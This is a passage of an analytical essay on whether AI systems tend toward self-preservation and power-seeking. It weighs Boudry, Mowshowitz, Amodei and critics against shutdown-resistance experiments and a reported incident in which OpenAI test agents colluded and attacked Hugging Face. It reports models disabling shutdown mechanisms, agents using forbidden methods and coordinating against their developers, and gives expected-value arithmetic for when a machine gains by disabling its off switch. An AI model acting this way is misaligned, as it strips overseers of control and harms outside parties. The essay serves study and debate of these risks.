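The coffee machine example shows when such a clause would work. Let *p* be the chance that somebody switches the machine off if it leaves the switch alone, and *q* the chance that people detect any interference and the clause takes effect. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.95 × (1 − *p*), and disabling it is worth 0.95 × (1 − *q*), so the machine does better to leave the switch alone whenever *q* is greater than *p*. With the earlier 10% chance of a switch-off, people would have to catch interference only slightly more than one time in ten, which is encouraging for Boudry. But if the machine knows, as HAL did,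 that people have already decided to switch it off, then *p* is 1, and the machine does better to disable the switch if it has any chance of escaping detection.

The clause also works only if the machine comes to value what its designers reward. A commenter in the Human Progress newsletter doubts this, because the objectives a system learns in training can differ from the reward its developers specified. The same commenter worries about models that recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Domestication in general has this problem, because breeders can select only for the behaviour they see. Breeders also select for traits other than docility, as they did with fighting bulls and attack dogs, and AI companies want systems that push past obstacles to finish the job as well as systems that obey.

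Boudry accepts some limits to the comparison. Domestic animals can go feral, and he thinks AI systems that escaped human control and replicated on their own would likely resist being switched off. He would probably ban self-replicating AI for that reason.

Domestication also lasts only while the breeders stay in charge, so Mowshowitz's question about competition and control applies to Boudry's argument. A company that lets its agents run unsupervised may outcompete one that checks every step.

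Experiments have since given both sides evidence to cite. Palisade Research's *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that several leading models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, and that how often they did so varied with the wording of the prompt. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigated the cause and found that the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, stopped resisting once the prompt said that complying with shutdown took priority.

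When a reader raised the Palisade results, Boudry replied that behaviour so sensitive to wording looks like role-play rather than a lasting wish to stay alive. He is right that this sensitivity counts against a survival instinct, but instrumental convergence doesn't predict one. The DeepMind team traced the behaviour to a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main goal, which is close to what one would expect from Mowshowitz's reply. A comment under *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* likewise concludes that models that care a lot about explicit instructions will stop when told clearly enough, and that this doesn't show they weren't reasoning from means to ends beforehand. Their stopping does show that instructions can outweigh such reasoning, at least in that setting. It is much less clear how far this holds for more capable systems, or for situations that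 no instruction covers.

The reader who had cited Palisade agreed that today's models have no stable drive to preserve themselves, but said they don't need one to prevent a shutdown. Boudry conceded that an AI can do a great deal of harm without human-style motives or even stable dispositions. But he thinks taking over the world against organised human resistance would require long-term planning and aims that persist from one situation to the next.

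In another exchange in the comments, Boudry offered a drone with orders to find its target and blow itself up as an example of an intelligent agent with no instinct for self-preservation. His correspondent answered that the drone has to preserve itself until it arrives, since it can't complete the mission if it explodes on the way. According to the convergence argument, a machine without a survival instinct should protect itself only as long as survival is useful. Boudry replied that the drone would still accept an order to call off the mission, which is true if its designers made that order count for more than the mission.

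By the end, the two agreed that self-preserving systems won't appear unless people build or breed them. The correspondent thought they still disagreed about how motivated people would be to do it.

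## Whether human words fit systems trained on human writing

People might accidentally build self-preserving machines by training them on human writing. A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of this writing, which is full of people who beg for their lives, scheme for promotion and die for their friends. Learning how such people behave helps the model predict what they will say next. Its developers then train it to respond as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant.

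Training on human writing complicates the dispute for both sides. Anyone who expects a chess program to fear death is projecting, because nothing that went into the program could have produced even an imitation of that fear. But a language model might well *act* afraid of death, because it has learned from many examples of people who were. LeCun and Zador are still right that natural selection never shaped AI, though it did shape the people who wrote the training text. Mowshowitz argues that a capable system would find the same means useful whatever it was made of, but a language model is a poor test of that claim. If one resists shutdown, it may have worked out that staying on serves its goal, or it may be imitating characters in fiction.

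### Goals, resemblance and feelings

People who disagree about whether an AI agent "wanted" something may be disagreeing about whether the system acts as if it had goals, whether it behaves much as a person would, or whether it has experiences such as fear or excitement.

None of these implies the others. A chess engine acts as if it wanted to win, but it isn't much like a person and presumably feels nothing. A chatbot can write a convincing love letter without pursuing any goal beyond finishing the letter. A mouse feels pain, but few people would call it humanlike.

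The claims also need different evidence. We can test the goal claim by putting an obstacle in the system's way and seeing what it does. We can test the resemblance claim by comparing the system's behaviour with that of people in a similar position. There is no agreed test for the feeling claim, and what a language model writes about its feelings is especially weak evidence, because it learned to write about feelings from people who had them. Mowshowitz's main reply depends only on the goal claim.

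### Amodei's case for complexity

In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the claim that models resemble humans to argue against more pessimistic writers. He takes the danger of misaligned AI seriously, but he rejects the argument that training capable systems leads almost inevitably to power-seeking. He thinks this argument tacitly assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found models to be psychologically far more complex. He says a model picks up many humanlike motivations and personas from the text it first learns from, and later training mostly selects among them. Training can also teach a model how to do a task, so it doesn't have to derive its means from its ends alone.

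The coffee machine had one goal. Amodei argues that real models have learned to care, in the behavioural sense, about many things. That is a good reason to doubt predictions based on the simplest version of the machine.

But the convergence argument doesn't require a single goal. A machine with twenty goals can't pursue any of them once it is off, and people with mixed motives still want money. The machine's behavior still depends on what else it values and how strongly, which the description "psychologically complex" doesn't specify. Later training could also make a model more single-minded than the one Amodei described, if its developers reward it mainly for finishing hard tasks.

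Amodei thinks humanlike models could still be dangerous. He suggests that a model might rebel partly because it learned from many stories in which AIs rebel, or that it might develop a personality we would call paranoid or violent in a person. Power-seeking could also be part of a persona. If so, storytellers did project human drives onto fictional computers, as the projection objection says, but the objection would be wrong about real models, which would have learned those drives from the fiction.

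### The quarrel over "civilizations"

The dispute grew much more intense after AI agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated without permission and attacked Hugging Face. Three outside researchers investigated for six days, according to Platformer, and published a 91-page report in late August. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel then retold the story for people who would not read the report.

*The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) describes three secret AI "civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI over three months. Patel compares one agent to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander the Great. He describes agents as "giddy with excitement" when they discover one another, and guesses that their failed attempts felt to them like a week of banging their heads against a wall.

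These phrases make different claims. Saying that agents coordinated to pursue a shared aim makes the goal claim. "Civilization" and the Macedonian kings add the resemblance claim, and "giddy" adds the feeling claim. Patel's evidence for the feeling claim is that the agents wrote excited messages. If he had reported only the messages, the story would be less vivid but would explain the events just as well.

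Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, called the account "dangerously misleading" and answered it phrase by phrase in a post. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprints most of that post. Seth wrote that the agents do not experience time or anything else, and that they cannot die because they were never alive. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, agreed and warned against getting lost in anthropomorphism.

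Seth is right to object to "giddy", since Patel offers no good evidence that the agents felt anything. But he goes too far in denying that agents want things, assume things or figure things out. He compares them to water, which "finds its way down a slope". In 1890 the psychologist William James contrasted iron filings, which will press for ever against a card placed between them and a magnet, with Romeo, who looks for a way over a wall that separates him from Juliet. Water is like the filings, but agents that meet an obstacle, try other routes and recruit help are behaving more like Romeo, whether or not they feel anything.

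Seth's remark that agents do what their code tells them is also less informative than it sounds. Engineers write the code that runs a language model, but nobody writes code that makes it seek out other agents. That behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training. Andreessen's "category error" argument relies on the same reasoning as Seth's remark.

Seth says the wording matters because it distracts people from OpenAI's lax testing, leads them to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights. The worry about rights concerns the claim about feeling, and it is reasonable if many readers took Patel literally. The worry about testing is about blame, and the economist Christian Catalini pressed it hardest, in a post that Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* (2026) quotes. Catalini wrote that the model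 "did not want to escape" and told readers to follow the money, because AI companies in a race have every incentive to neglect security.

People can describe an AI in human words and still blame the company, though. Patel himself calls AI training "kinda sloppy" and says OpenAI seems to have been lazy about checking for cheating. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that if a group of overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, nobody would need to prove that interns lack minds before blaming OpenAI.

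In an addendum, Patel defended using the language of intention when behaviour is "impossible to make sense of without these concepts". He added that he would readily call an alien species that behaved this way a civilization. Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, argues that someone who thinks of agents as broadly humanlike will be less surprised by them than someone who thinks of them as programs that parrot text. During the incident, agents collaborated on tasks that brought them no immediate benefit, divided into planners and executors, and gave up their own chances for the group, while some argued or refused to take part.

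Goedecke separates this from any claim about consciousness. Saying that the chess engine Stockfish is trying to protect its king is more useful than saying that it is multiplying numbers, though both are true. We say that Amazon wants something without supposing that the company has feelings, and that Hamlet wants justice though he is fictional. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance.

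The Stockfish example strongly supports the goal claim. It gives little support to the resemblance claim, which Goedecke most wants to defend, because we can predict the engine's moves without imagining it as human. His list of social behaviour is better evidence, but some people make sacrifices for a group and others refuse, so the theory that agents are like people is consistent with either behaviour. To show that the theory predicts better, someone would have to say beforehand which agents would refuse, or how many.

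He also credits the humanlike view with arguably predicting cooperative, self-sacrificing agents as early as 2009, but the LessWrong essay he links to, "Bayesians vs. Barbarians", is mainly about whether a society of rational people could win a war. Goedecke admits that it is partly unfair to judge the other side's view of what AI is like by its poor predictions about AI's abilities.

*How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) describes opposite views within Google DeepMind. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher there, wanted researchers to drop loaded terms such as "suicide" and "self-sacrificing". Her colleague Henry Shevlin warned of "*insufficient* anthropomorphism", because people who think of these systems as tools will expect them to be more passive and less intelligent than they are. An OpenAI researcher known as Roon thought that picturing "guys living in computers" would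 probably prepare people for the future better than the alternative.

Shevlin and Roon make practical claims about which mistake does more harm, and the answer may depend on who makes the mistake. Picturing guys in a computer will probably lead a security engineer to take sensible precautions, but it may lead a lonely user to trust a product too much.

In a June 2026 paper whose abstract appears in Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism*, Adrian de Wynter describes building and training a simple neural network inside the video game Age of Empires II. He points out that one could in principle do the same with LEGO or the Greater Boston Area. He argues only that researchers who ascribe human attributes to language models could be wrong, not that the models lack those attributes. The example is awkward for anyone who thinks a model's fluent writing proves that it feels something, since they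 would have to say the same of an enormous LEGO computer. It is much less awkward for the goal claim, because a LEGO computer that ran the same model with the same internet access would send the same messages, though it might take centuries.

### What Mowshowitz says the incident confirmed

Mowshowitz's post of 29 August on Don't Worry About the Vase came out before most of this quarrel. He says he will focus on the agents' "interactions, thinking and motives", and he writes in one section heading that they mostly joined the attack "Because They Wanted The Results". He plainly doesn't share Seth's view that such words are out of place.

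Mowshowitz calls the events "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels at once than he had considered possible. He writes that if someone had posted them as a story on LessWrong, readers would have complained that the AIs were too idealized and did strange things nobody had trained them to do. *HuggingFace Attack Postmortem*, his follow-up on the reactions at Don't Worry About the Vase, begins with the question of how to make the rest of the world take the matter seriously. Goedecke links to this follow-up for the agents' social behaviour.

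In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, lists five things she had badly wrong when she began. She had expected a few agents that broke out separately, several that came from a single parent, or a test that put agents together on purpose. She found that 1,200 separate agents had made contact and that 700 of them had worked together on the attack. People had predicted that capable systems would use means their developers had forbidden, but "exactly" is too strong, because at least one well-informed person who worried about AI did not foresee the form this took.

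Human vocabulary has also spread among writers who used to warn against it. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, repeat Patel's word "civilizations" and describe agents that pressured one another, chose leaders and investigated their own mortality. This is compatible with the book's supplement, where Yudkowsky and Soares objected to *predicting* an AI's actions from human motives such as resentment, which is different from describing what agents did in human terms. Readers can easily miss the distinction, however, and sceptics who have complained about projection for years will feel vindicated.

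### Convergence, imitation or training

Instrumental convergence explains one of Mowshowitz's findings well. He reports that a "clear secondary motivation" for the agents was to gain general knowledge and capability, which help with nearly any task. He also notes that each of the 700 agents set aside its own task to join the attack. Their final goals weren't very different, though, since the tasks were all items in one test and every agent was trying to get a passing mark. This isn't a clear case, then, of different goals leading to the same means.

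Convergence alone less easily explains why agents often acted purely to help their peers. An agent that cares only about its own mark would place no value on another agent's success. Mowshowitz says the agents behaved roughly as functional decision theory would predict. Under this theory, an agent chooses as though it were also choosing for every other agent that reasons the same way.

Suppose that helping takes 1 point from an agent and gives another agent 3, and that the other agent faces the same choice. If their choices are unrelated, each agent ends up 1 point better off by not helping. If the agents are copies that will choose alike, each gains 2 points if they help and nothing if they don't. In general, if an agent's decision to help raises the chance that the other will help by *d*, the agent gains 3*d* − 1 points on average, so helping benefits the agent when *d* is more than a third.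 *d* could easily be that high for copies of one model in similar situations, but often would not be for human strangers.

Patel mentions a debate on Twitter about whether the agents really sacrificed themselves or were going to fail anyway and so had nothing to lose. If an agent expects to fail whatever it does, helping doesn't hurt its chances. Even a slight tendency to be helpful would then be enough to explain why it helped, and developers train assistants to be helpful.

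According to Patel, OpenAI was also training this model to collaborate with other agents and to be "highly persistent", even on problems that seemed impossible. Some of its training tasks were mistakenly set up in a way that made them impossible, and agents that got around the restrictions could score higher. The programmer Simon Willison gives a similar explanation. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers give a model a goal that a computer can check and let it take any steps to reach it. Willison infers that the models lacked restraint because developers add it later. That inference is less certain, since Patel says the attack happened during an evaluation after this training had finished, and it depends on how much safety training the model had received by then.

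Training for persistence explains why so many agents kept going when they could have reported that the task was impossible. It also explains much of their teamwork without appeal to human nature or decision theory. If Patel is right, the developers Boudry compares to breeders were selecting in this case for stubbornness rather than docility.

Persistence doesn't determine what an agent will try next, though. A system that was only persistent would keep repeating the same failed attempt. These agents looked for something that would work, and found methods their instructions had ruled out. So the training explanation and the convergence explanation fit together fairly well. Training made the agents search hard for a way to get a passing mark, and a hard search turned up forbidden methods among others. The remaining disagreement is about how much of this developers can avoid. If a version of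 the model without the persistence training were given the same tasks, giving up and saying so would favour Boudry's view, while looking for accomplices too would favour Mowshowitz's.

Imitation of human writing best explains the manner of the attack. Gizmodo reports that the agents called themselves a "collective" and a "swarm", wrote of sacrifice and sent some messages in capitals. Mowshowitz found cases of recruitment and peer pressure, which are common in accounts of human groups. Imitation is a weaker explanation for why so many agents took part. People in large groups of strangers often leave the work to others, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the agents' message board during the attack joined in.

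Mowshowitz calls the incident "straight up rationalist fiction, except it is real". This is a problem for his claim about prediction, because a model trained on internet text has very likely learned from rationalist fiction and from years of essays about what a dangerous AI would do. The predictions are less impressive because the model may have learned its behavior from them. Researchers could test this by training a model on text without such writing and giving it the same tasks. If the agents still sought knowledge and allies, they couldn't be doing so by imitating that writing.

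The number of agents is also less informative than it looks. Seven hundred agents running the same model and reading each other's messages are closer to a single case than to seven hundred people who independently chose to join an attack.

The agents' self-sacrifice is most relevant to the original objection. LeCun and Zador said that machines would have no survival instinct, and agents that gave up their own chances for the group certainly don't seem to have had one. But LeCun and Zador also expected a machine without that instinct to serve the goals people set for it, and these agents attacked another company.
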